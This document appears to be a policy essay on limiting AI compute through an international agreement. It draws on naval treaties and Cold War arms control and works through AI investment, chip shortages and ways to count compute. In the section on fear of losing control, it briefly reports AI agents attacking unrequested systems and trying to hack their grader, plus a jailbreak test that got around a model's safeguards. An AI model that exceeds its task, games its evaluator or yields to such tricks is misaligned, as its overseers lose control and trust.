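Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S now stands for the surplus from the deal, all of which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because a new weapon soon becomes known.

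Suppose the surplus is 35 (as in the first version of the example), the gain is 60 and the cost is 1. If a secret effort has a 25 percent chance of success in each period, the deal holds when the watching state would detect at least 20 percent of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success is 50 percent, the state needs to detect about 66 percent. Monitoring can be imperfect in both cases, but it has to be much better when a weapon can be built quickly.

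States can sometimes monitor an agreement well enough with their own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman call such an agreement a closed deal. The limits on battleships were closed deals. In 1932 the British Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because states could quickly use conscripts and civilian aircraft factories for war. Britain resisted inspection, partly because inspectors might discover that some of its military stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level". France might then have doubted that Britain could defend it against Germany. The interwar powers never agreed to limit their armies or air forces.

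Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction while it was trying to have him overthrown. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programs but also guarded Saddam. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq kept obstructing inspections even though it had suspended its programs by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

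If a government is building in order to bargain, extra leverage helps with only part of this problem. A bigger program can raise the cost of the race, which makes the deal more valuable and cheating less tempting, but it doesn't reduce the danger that inspectors pose to the country that admits them.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder when the limited item is large, slow to produce, unlike civilian goods and far from other secrets. If both sides trusted an impartial inspector who reported only "complying" or "not complying", they would avoid the trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the analysis to technologies whose civilian uses states want to keep while limiting the military ones. AI is such a technology, and Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify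 limits on its military use.

### Safeguard and the 1972 agreements

President Richard Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defense system on 14 March 1969. Its nuclear-armed interceptors were meant to protect American Minuteman missiles against a Soviet attack and give the population some cover against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The plan allowed for up to twelve sites. Even Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose, according to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010). Some wanted only to protect the missiles. Others saw the system as a first step toward defending cities and expected to propose more sites unless arms control made them unnecessary. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on a key vote, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor.

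The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began that November. The administration repeatedly told Congress that a vote against missile defense would undercut the American negotiators. Congress still funded only a few sites, and by 1970 defending the whole country was no longer a serious goal, as documents from the National Security Archive show.

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* explains that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date and barred both countries from building a nationwide missile defense. It allowed each country two defense sites, which a later protocol cut to one. The five-year Interim Agreement limited the number of missile launchers. The United States gave up the rest of Safeguard, and the Soviet Union gave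 up a wider defense of its own and accepted a temporary ceiling on its offensive missiles.

Defenders of bargaining chips treat this as their best case. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger certainly knew that American missile defense worried Moscow. But the program they traded had little support at home. Hayes argues that Congress was unlikely to pay for much more of it anyway, and that the Soviets apparently wanted to test a new generation of missiles more than add to the old ones. On this view, each side gave up something it could easily spare. The fate of the one site the United States completed, in North Dakota, supports him. It became fully operational on 28 September 1975, Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and the army withdrew it from service the following February. Safeguard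 had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

In the worked example's terms, F was low, and the Soviets may have thought it was higher. That would make Safeguard a good bargaining chip, at least for a government that could keep its doubts private, but the Senate had been airing those doubts publicly for months.

Coe and Vaynman argue instead that the two countries, which had failed to agree on a similar freeze in 1964, succeeded in 1972 because satellites had become good enough to count missiles without inspectors. If this is right, Safeguard may have given the Soviets a reason to bargain, but it could not have produced a treaty eight years earlier.

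SALT also left out MIRVs, which mattered more than Safeguard because they let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The United States was developing them in the same years, and Hayes blames the program's momentum for the failure to ban them. Satellites could detect MIRV tests but could not show how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Once the Americans had finished testing, the Soviets would not accept a ban.

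Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, puts more of the blame on the Pentagon. Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban partly because Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed one, though Kissinger blamed the Soviets. Laird and the chiefs also made their support for SALT conditional on a broad program of new strategic weapons, so Nixon gave up one program in the negotiations but agreed to several others to win support at home. Between 1971 and 1980, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled.

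### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In December 1979, NATO explicitly linked building weapons to bargaining over them. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets throughout Western Europe. NATO's members decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, made up of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel all of them if the Soviets scrapped their own missiles of this class. Together, the plan and the offer made a very clear compellent threat in Schelling's sense, with a date, a number of missiles and a condition for stopping.

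The date passed without an agreement. American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and on 8 December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Several hundred of the American missiles were already in Europe by then, so the trade included finished weapons.

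This looks like a success for building, but building alone does not easily explain the four-year delay. Costlow points out that Reagan's approach to arms control barely changed between 1983 and 1987, whereas Gorbachev's rise transformed the politics. According to Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), the deal surprised almost everybody, and Schelling was one of several prominent experts who had thought arms control was finished. Jane Vaynman has since argued more broadly that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

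Inspection was another obstacle. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Coe and Vaynman recount that in the second round, American officials proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments were still arguing about verification after they had settled the other main terms.

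The new missiles probably mattered, since without them NATO would have had much less to offer. But they had been arriving for more than a year before Gorbachev took power, and Moscow had not agreed to Reagan's terms. Gorbachev may have valued the same trade differently from his predecessors. The change in inspection plans also removed an objection that more missiles could not have resolved.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative at Reykjavik

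Reagan proposed a new missile defense on 23 March 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program that proposed some space-based weapons, and the United States was not close to completing any system. SDI still alarmed Moscow enough that Gorbachev offered large concessions in exchange for limits on it.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed halving long-range nuclear forces and removing medium-range missiles from Europe, and by the end they were talking about abolishing all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement. Reagan had promised to share the finished defense with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev did not believe him.

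SDI resembles the version of the example in which the leader gains 30 from building. The Soviet Union was willing to make concessions, but Reagan valued the program too highly to trade it away. Many of his supporters agreed. Before one of his meetings with Gorbachev, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that "no conceivable Soviet offer" of cuts in offensive weapons could justify giving up or delaying SDI.

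In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle the medium-range missiles separately from SDI, and the INF Treaty later that year put no limit on the program. SDI's admirers still credit it with bringing the Soviets back to the talks in 1985 and with the size of their offers. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter from a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, attributes their return to Reagan's re-election. SDI may well have increased what Gorbachev was prepared to offer in Reykjavik, but it also prevented a deal there, and the 1987 treaty became possible only when he stopped asking for limits on SDI.

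*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in arms control, Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, used the language of strategic stability to reshape the nuclear balance in America's favor. A government with that aim would willingly trade away weapons it could spare and keep the ones that gave it an advantage.

### Chips that governments kept

In December 1982, a former participant in the arms talks wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* that, during the decade of SALT, supporters had at some point described virtually every new strategic weapon as a bargaining chip, and that the United States had deployed all of them in quantity except missile defenses. Cruise missiles had been one such chip, and the Pentagon was by then planning to buy more than 8,500 long-range ones. The writer was arguing against funding the MX, a new long-range missile, and did not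 list every program, so this is an interested witness's testimony rather than a count. It does agree with what Miller found about the growth in warheads.

Hayes explains that a rival will not make concessions in exchange for a program that looks half-hearted, so the government has to keep it moving and defend it in public. Over time, contractors, officers and officials come to depend on the program for their careers, and other people come to believe the public defense. The other side then needs bargaining chips of its own. If two countries start out equal and both insist on staying equal, neither can trade a weapon it values for one the other never much wanted, because it would end up behind. They spend the talks trading these bargaining chips for each other, and anything the agreement leaves out adds to both arsenals. By the mid-1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk, Schelling also thought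 that the negotiations often seemed to be driving the arms race.

Safeguard is the obvious counterexample. Twenty years of expensive work on missile defense produced no lasting momentum, which Spinardi attributes to political commitment that had been fragile from the start. His explanation supports the critics' case as much as it weakens it, because it suggests that governments can most easily trade the programs they least want. Lamberth and Scharre similarly say that arms control in general succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

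The critics suggest leading by restraint instead. The Christian Science Monitor's writer thought Congress could best push the negotiators toward a ban on missiles like the MX by refusing to fund the MX. Hayes wanted the United States to announce modest cuts, such as retiring its old B-52 bombers without replacing them, and publicly challenge the Soviets to match them. He considered the risk low because the weapons to be cut added little to American security. Britain had taken a bolder step of this kind in 1919, when it stopped building warships, but the Americans did not follow.

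## Are the rivals under enough strain to want a limit?

Britain and Japan went to the Washington Naval Conference doubting they could afford a naval race. In AI, the heaviest financial strain falls on American companies, which own most of the buildout that the US government would be offering to stop. China is short of chips, and more money would not quickly fix that. Whether a strained government wants a limit also depends on what it expects to gain by waiting.

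### American money

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Some of this spending was not for AI. About a third of Amazon's share, for instance, went to businesses outside its cloud division.

| | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
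|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than they brought in.

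So the companies are borrowing to build data centers. The Federal Reserve examined this financing in November, and Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes its findings in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Seven large technology firms had also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and taken on at least $2 trillion more in guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The Fed cautions against comparing these sums directly with debt, partly because they count a dollar due in ten years the same as a dollar due tomorrow. Some of the debt lasts much longer than Google's servers, which have a useful life of about six years. Meta has sold bonds that run to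 2065, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has sold a 100-year note, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI's debt bill*.

The companies have chosen this strain and think they can bear it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that "we can fund this plan", and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. If anyone stops them soon, it may be their lenders. Brill (2026) argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. He runs a bond business at the investment firm Invesco, so he would be among those refusing to lend.

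### Do data centers pay for themselves?

A battleship cost its owner money every year it was afloat, whereas a data center can earn money. This is the most important difference between the naval and AI buildouts, because a builder that profits from building has little reason to accept a limit.

Customers want the computing. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, almost triple the year-earlier figure, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic took in about $17 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026), though it counts sales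 through its cloud partners more fully than OpenAI does.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $10.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. The company lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. But its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters and its costs by about $4.1 billion, so growth has not yet reduced the loss.

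Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networks and the rest to data centers, which last between seven and forty years. If the other three companies divide their spending the same way and the buildings last twenty years, the data centers must earn roughly $92 billion a year for the next six years to cover depreciation on the roughly $730 billion the four plan to spend in 2026. That doesn't include electricity, staff or interest. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $108 billion a year.

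That comparison is unfair in both directions. The four companies have many other customers, and some of the money is for warehouses and ordinary computing. But AI developers pass on only part of their revenue to the companies whose computers they rent, and next year's spending will add more costs. Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a Bank of England warning that large firms can be investors, customers and suppliers at the same time. For example, a chip designer that invests in a developer, which then buys its chips, is partly funding its own sales.

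None of this proves that the buildout will lose money, but revenue probably has to keep growing about as fast as spending. Bargaining depends on what the owners expect, and they would be unlikely to plan a larger buildout for 2027 if they expected losses. A government that told them to stop would be taking away profits they still expect.

### Chinese money

Chinese companies invest on a much smaller scale. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon now spends more than that in a single quarter. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which at third-quarter rates would be less than $3 billion a quarter for the six combined. Anthropic, which competes with those firms and wants tighter export controls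 on them, argues that they have neither the revenue nor the capital to keep up.

But China may be able to afford more than its small budgets suggest, because its companies cannot buy most of the chips they want. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying that bans on chip shipments were the problem and money never had been. The state can also pay for things that companies would not, because Beijing can consider its chip fund of close to $100 billion worthwhile even without a commercial return.

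If chips became plentiful, China could still struggle to pay for a buildout on the American scale, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It doesn't face that expense yet, whereas the Japanese government was already struggling to pay for its warships in 1921.

### What China cannot buy

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The ratio can fall even if Huawei makes more chips every year, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Google and Amazon are also making more of their own chips.

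Chinese chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on a chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer, and it cannot legally sell them to China. China also struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor in an AI chip.

A shortage of chips does not push a government toward a limit the way a shortage of money does. Japan could have kept building its fleet for a while by wrecking its budget, so the naval treaty saved it money. A compute limit would save China much less, because China can't get the chips anyway. It would also freeze China's position near its weakest, after years of heavy state spending meant to end the shortage. Chinese executives feel the shortage and want more chips. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the effect of supplying American chips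 to China "huge, really huge". A limit would give them no more chips unless Washington loosened its export controls in return.

Beijing still has a reason to settle early, because if Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's, a freeze in 2027 would leave China further behind than a freeze today. Katō Tomosaburō reasoned this way in 1921, but he had already given up on his fleet, and Chinese leaders do not appear to have given up on chips.

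American companies are also short of chips and finished sites, but only because they want so many. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Such delays slow the buildout but don't give anyone a reason to want a treaty.

### Electricity

China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. Solar and wind farms reach full output only part of the time, so the gap in usable power is smaller than those figures suggest, but still large. Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths. Egan warned in 2025 that permits and regulation could keep American companies from getting the electricity they need, and that undemocratic countries with spare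 power and fewer rules were rushing to build.

Chinese data centers need more electricity than American ones. Huawei's site at Horinger uses about two and a half times as much as Colossus 2 for the same computing, but China can apparently supply the extra power.

Electricity therefore puts some pressure on the United States and almost none on China, and it gives Beijing a reason to wait. If Chinese factories ever solved the chip problem, China could probably connect new data centers faster than the United States, and a ceiling agreed in 2026 would stop it from using that advantage.

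### Voters

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. Five others banned data centers outright. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

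The opposition has also reached higher offices. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) recounts that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Candidates attacked a tax exemption for data centers that was projected to cost Texas $3.3 billion.

These votes resemble the American mood of 1921, when taxpayers wanted to spend less on warships, but they do not show that voters want an agreement with China. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI expansion as the main concerns, and a company can address the first two by paying for its own power or building elsewhere. The measures also came from places where opponents were organized enough to get them on the ballot,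 so a margin of 40 to 1 overstates national opposition. Still, a president who wanted to halt construction would find plenty of domestic support, and a rival might decide to concede nothing and wait for American voters to halt it.

Chinese citizens cannot vote down a data center. Their government also censors what they say, so outsiders have little way of knowing how people living near the sites feel about them.

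### If AI investment fell

Investors are already nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October, wiping out $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud business was booming. The Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in its May survey.

If lenders pulled back, the companies that lose money would have to cut first. OpenAI is raising new funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off going public until 2027, so it depends on private investors for now. Its cuts would hurt the cloud companies that rent computing capacity to it. Customers have committed to most of the American capacity under construction, but those commitments depend on the customers' ability to pay. Losses could then spread to pension funds, insurers and banks, which hold much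 of the debt.

Early in such a slump, an agreed halt might look attractive to the owners. A government order might release them from some of their contracts for capacity they no longer wanted, depending on the terms. Everyone would also stop together, so no company would lose its place by stopping first. American firms might quietly lobby for a limit that they would fight in a boom.

Within months, though, there might be little left to trade. A company needs only an afternoon to cancel a site it has announced but not started building, and Beijing would not make concessions in return for a halt that lenders had already imposed. The naval conference took twelve weeks from Hughes's speech to the signing. Talks about compute would have to fit between the owners' first doubts and their cancellations, a period that diplomats could not plan for.

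A slump would not remove existing computing capacity. The Fed compared the buildout with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, whose cables stayed in the ground after many of the companies that laid them went bankrupt. Finished data centers would probably keep running under new owners, perhaps more cheaply. Stronger companies might buy half-built data centers and finish them, whereas no one could have bought an unfinished battleship to rent out.

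An American slump would also put most of the strain on the United States, whereas in 1921 all three naval powers were in recession. China is held back more by a lack of chips than a lack of credit, so it could keep building at its own pace while the leader slowed. A worldwide loss of faith in AI would affect Chinese AI firms too, because they also have shareholders, some of whom, Anthropic notes, already doubt whether the models can make money. But Beijing could replace private investors with state money more easily than Washington could, and it might prefer to wait for the gap to shrink.

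### Fear of losing control

Danger can give a country a reason to want a limit even while it is making money. In the earlier worked example, a danger that only the leading side believed in was enough to reopen the bargaining range. If that holds for AI, American leaders' fears matter most, although those fears would also make their threat to keep building less convincing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of an American AI company, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He worries that they could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried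 to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei runs Anthropic and holds no public office, and he is asking for less than a compute limit. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company. Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last of his three steps, to be attempted "to the extent this is possible". He also expects the United States to keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown, whereas Harding's rivals gave up ships they wanted. A better test of American fear would be whether leaders in Washington would accept a smaller lead in exchange for a safer race. In May, Anthropic was arguing for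 a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Officials in Washington have mostly talked about winning. In 2025, Egan quoted Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, as saying the country had a duty to promote its technological leadership. Anthropic said many members of Congress and the administration supported export controls and selling American AI abroad. The July petition from more than 1,300 AI company employees shows that people close to the technology are worried, but they have no power to sign a treaty.

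There is less evidence from Beijing, and it is mixed. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments thereby publicly acknowledged the danger, but neither had to give up any chips. Anthropic says growing numbers of researchers in China's labs and policy circles worry about AI safety, but that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures describe companies, and a government can be more worried than the companies it regulates. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making Chinese labs look careless.

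Fear of AI is also easy to confuse with fear of the other country's AI, which has the opposite effect. When Anthropic gave selected partners a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. A government that reacts this way will want more compute. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the OpenAI incident, because the agents there had escaped their own operators' control.

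The British and Japanese governments could read about each other's money troubles in the newspapers, but neither Washington nor Beijing can easily tell whether the other truly fears losing control of AI or is using safety as an excuse to slow its rival down. Fear can change much faster than a budget, though, and a serious accident might persuade both governments of the danger within weeks. If the accident began in one country's systems, the other might conclude only that its rival had been careless.

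## Could the two sides agree how to count compute, and check the count?

Two governments that both wanted a limit would still need something to count. Naval negotiators in 1921 counted the tonnage of capital ships. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, writes in its commentary *AI Dialogue with China*, "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." The institute argues that no count of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tracks the model's abilities, and that a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

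Both points concern models and research, whereas a compute limit would count hardware or its use. Tonnage was also an imprecise measure, since two battleships of equal weight could differ in speed, armor and guns. It was still useful because it roughly tracked a fleet's strength and a rival could estimate it from outside. Several measures of compute do about as well, but they give different estimates of how far behind China is. A unit good enough for comparing two countries can also be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

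### Six ways to count

Training FLOP is the unit that best tracks a model's abilities. A common ceiling on each run would hold both countries to the same limit, though Colossus 2 could reach it about 18 times as fast as Huawei's site at Horinger. A developer could evade the ceiling by declaring one run as several. It could also stop just below the ceiling and improve the model afterward, for example by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a newer source of gains. The developer could also misreport a run's total, because outsiders can't see it.

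FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware can run, regardless of how its owner uses it. An inspector who knows which chips a site holds can look up their speeds, but the data sheets leave room for dispute. An H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Nvidia also usually advertises speeds that assume a shortcut called sparsity. Epoch AI notes that this doubles the figure and does not apply to most uses. Two honest officials could therefore give speeds for the same chip that differ fourfold.

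China's own compute figures are hard to interpret without knowing the arithmetic precision they assume. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit.

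Total processing performance, the measure in American export rules, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed gets the same score at either precision, so for most chips this measure gives the same ratios as FLOP per second. The exception is a chip with no 8-bit mode. Its score relative to an H100 is twice as high by total processing performance as by Epoch AI's method, which uses the chip's 16-bit speed in place of the missing 8-bit speed.

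Any unit a treaty used to count compute would encourage chip designers to design around it, as Nvidia did with American export rules. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips by their arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of their links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. After the rules tightened a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth.

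H100-equivalents are FLOP per second divided by a constant, so they have the same weaknesses as FLOP per second. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, because that work depends heavily on memory. If each H20 counted as one H100, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100-equivalents. The measure may instead overstate the compute of Huawei's chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that their rated speed may not reflect real performance.

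Estimates of the US-China ratio vary widely even in this one unit. Epoch AI's customs-based count gives about 7 to 1. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that also draws on Epoch AI's data, gives shares of 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. These estimates put China at 8 to 20 percent of American strength, a wider range than the 60 to 70 percent in dispute for Japan at the naval talks.

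Megawatts are the easiest unit to observe, because a data center's cooling equipment has to match its power. The United States has only about twice China's capacity across data centers of all kinds. For AI chips alone, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership database to put China's share at about 11% of the world's gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the same database for China's share of the chips themselves, which is 1.12 million of 20.2 million, or under 6%. China looks stronger in megawatts because its chips need more power for the same work. An owner could get around a megawatt limit by installing more efficient chips, or by describing an AI site as ordinary cloud storage.

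Money is the weakest candidate. Epoch AI prices every site at the same rate per gigawatt, so its dollar ratios are the same as its power ratios. Company spending can be compared instead, and Amazon's third-quarter spending on its cloud division was about 12 times the quarterly average of Alibaba's three-year pledge. But governments can subsidize chips, and companies can set the prices they charge their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so a fixed budget would buy about 50% more computing each year.

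| Unit | United States to China | Colossus 2 to Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 1 to 1 under a common ceiling | 1 to 1 under a common ceiling |
| FLOP per second, total processing performance or H100-equivalents | between 5 to 1 and 12 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Megawatts | 2 to 1 for all data centers | 7 to 1 |
| Money | 12 to 1 for Amazon's cloud spending against Alibaba's pledge | 7 to 1 at a flat rate per gigawatt |

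The H100-equivalent seems the best of these for a limit on what each country owns. Analysts already use it, and anyone can calculate it from a chip's data sheet. It leaves out memory, much as a ship's standard displacement left out fuel, but negotiators might accept that because both sides can calculate it.

The two sides would still have reasons to argue for other units. China could cite megawatts to support its case for a larger share. But a freeze at present levels would favor the United States if it were measured in megawatts, because American companies can replace old chips with better ones than Chinese companies can buy.

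### From a 10-megawatt site to a treaty threshold

A limit on training needs a way to convert hardware into training FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of that, because they spend much of their time waiting for data, and run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

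10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In 8-bit arithmetic the total could be twice as high.

The most detailed draft treaty sets its limits far below this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI thinks that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

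The 10-megawatt site would do 35 times the banned amount in its 100 days. It would pass the monitoring threshold in 42 minutes and the ban in about three days. The ban would also have covered some models already in use in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

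A site that took the full 100 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 290 H100s and 0.3 megawatts. The draft therefore prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, rather than relying on finding large buildings. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same 40% use, sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the banned level.

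Other drafts are far more permissive. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set ceilings, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10-megawatt site would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Two of the four proposals also cap a site's speed, one of them at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is the peak speed of the same 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Governments could enforce that cap mainly by watching large sites, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require them to track almost every AI chip in the world.

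### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

A fixed ceiling on compute weakens as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers express this improvement. If an innovation cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third, its efficiency gain is 3, and a developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by that gain. Effective compute therefore keeps growing as methods improve, even after actual compute reaches the ceiling.

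Estimates of the rate differ widely. The table shows how each rate, if it continued, would affect a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the time until a developer could stay within the ceiling and still match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Gain after two years | Time to match a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 | 4 | 6.6 years |
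| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8 | 8 | 4.4 years |
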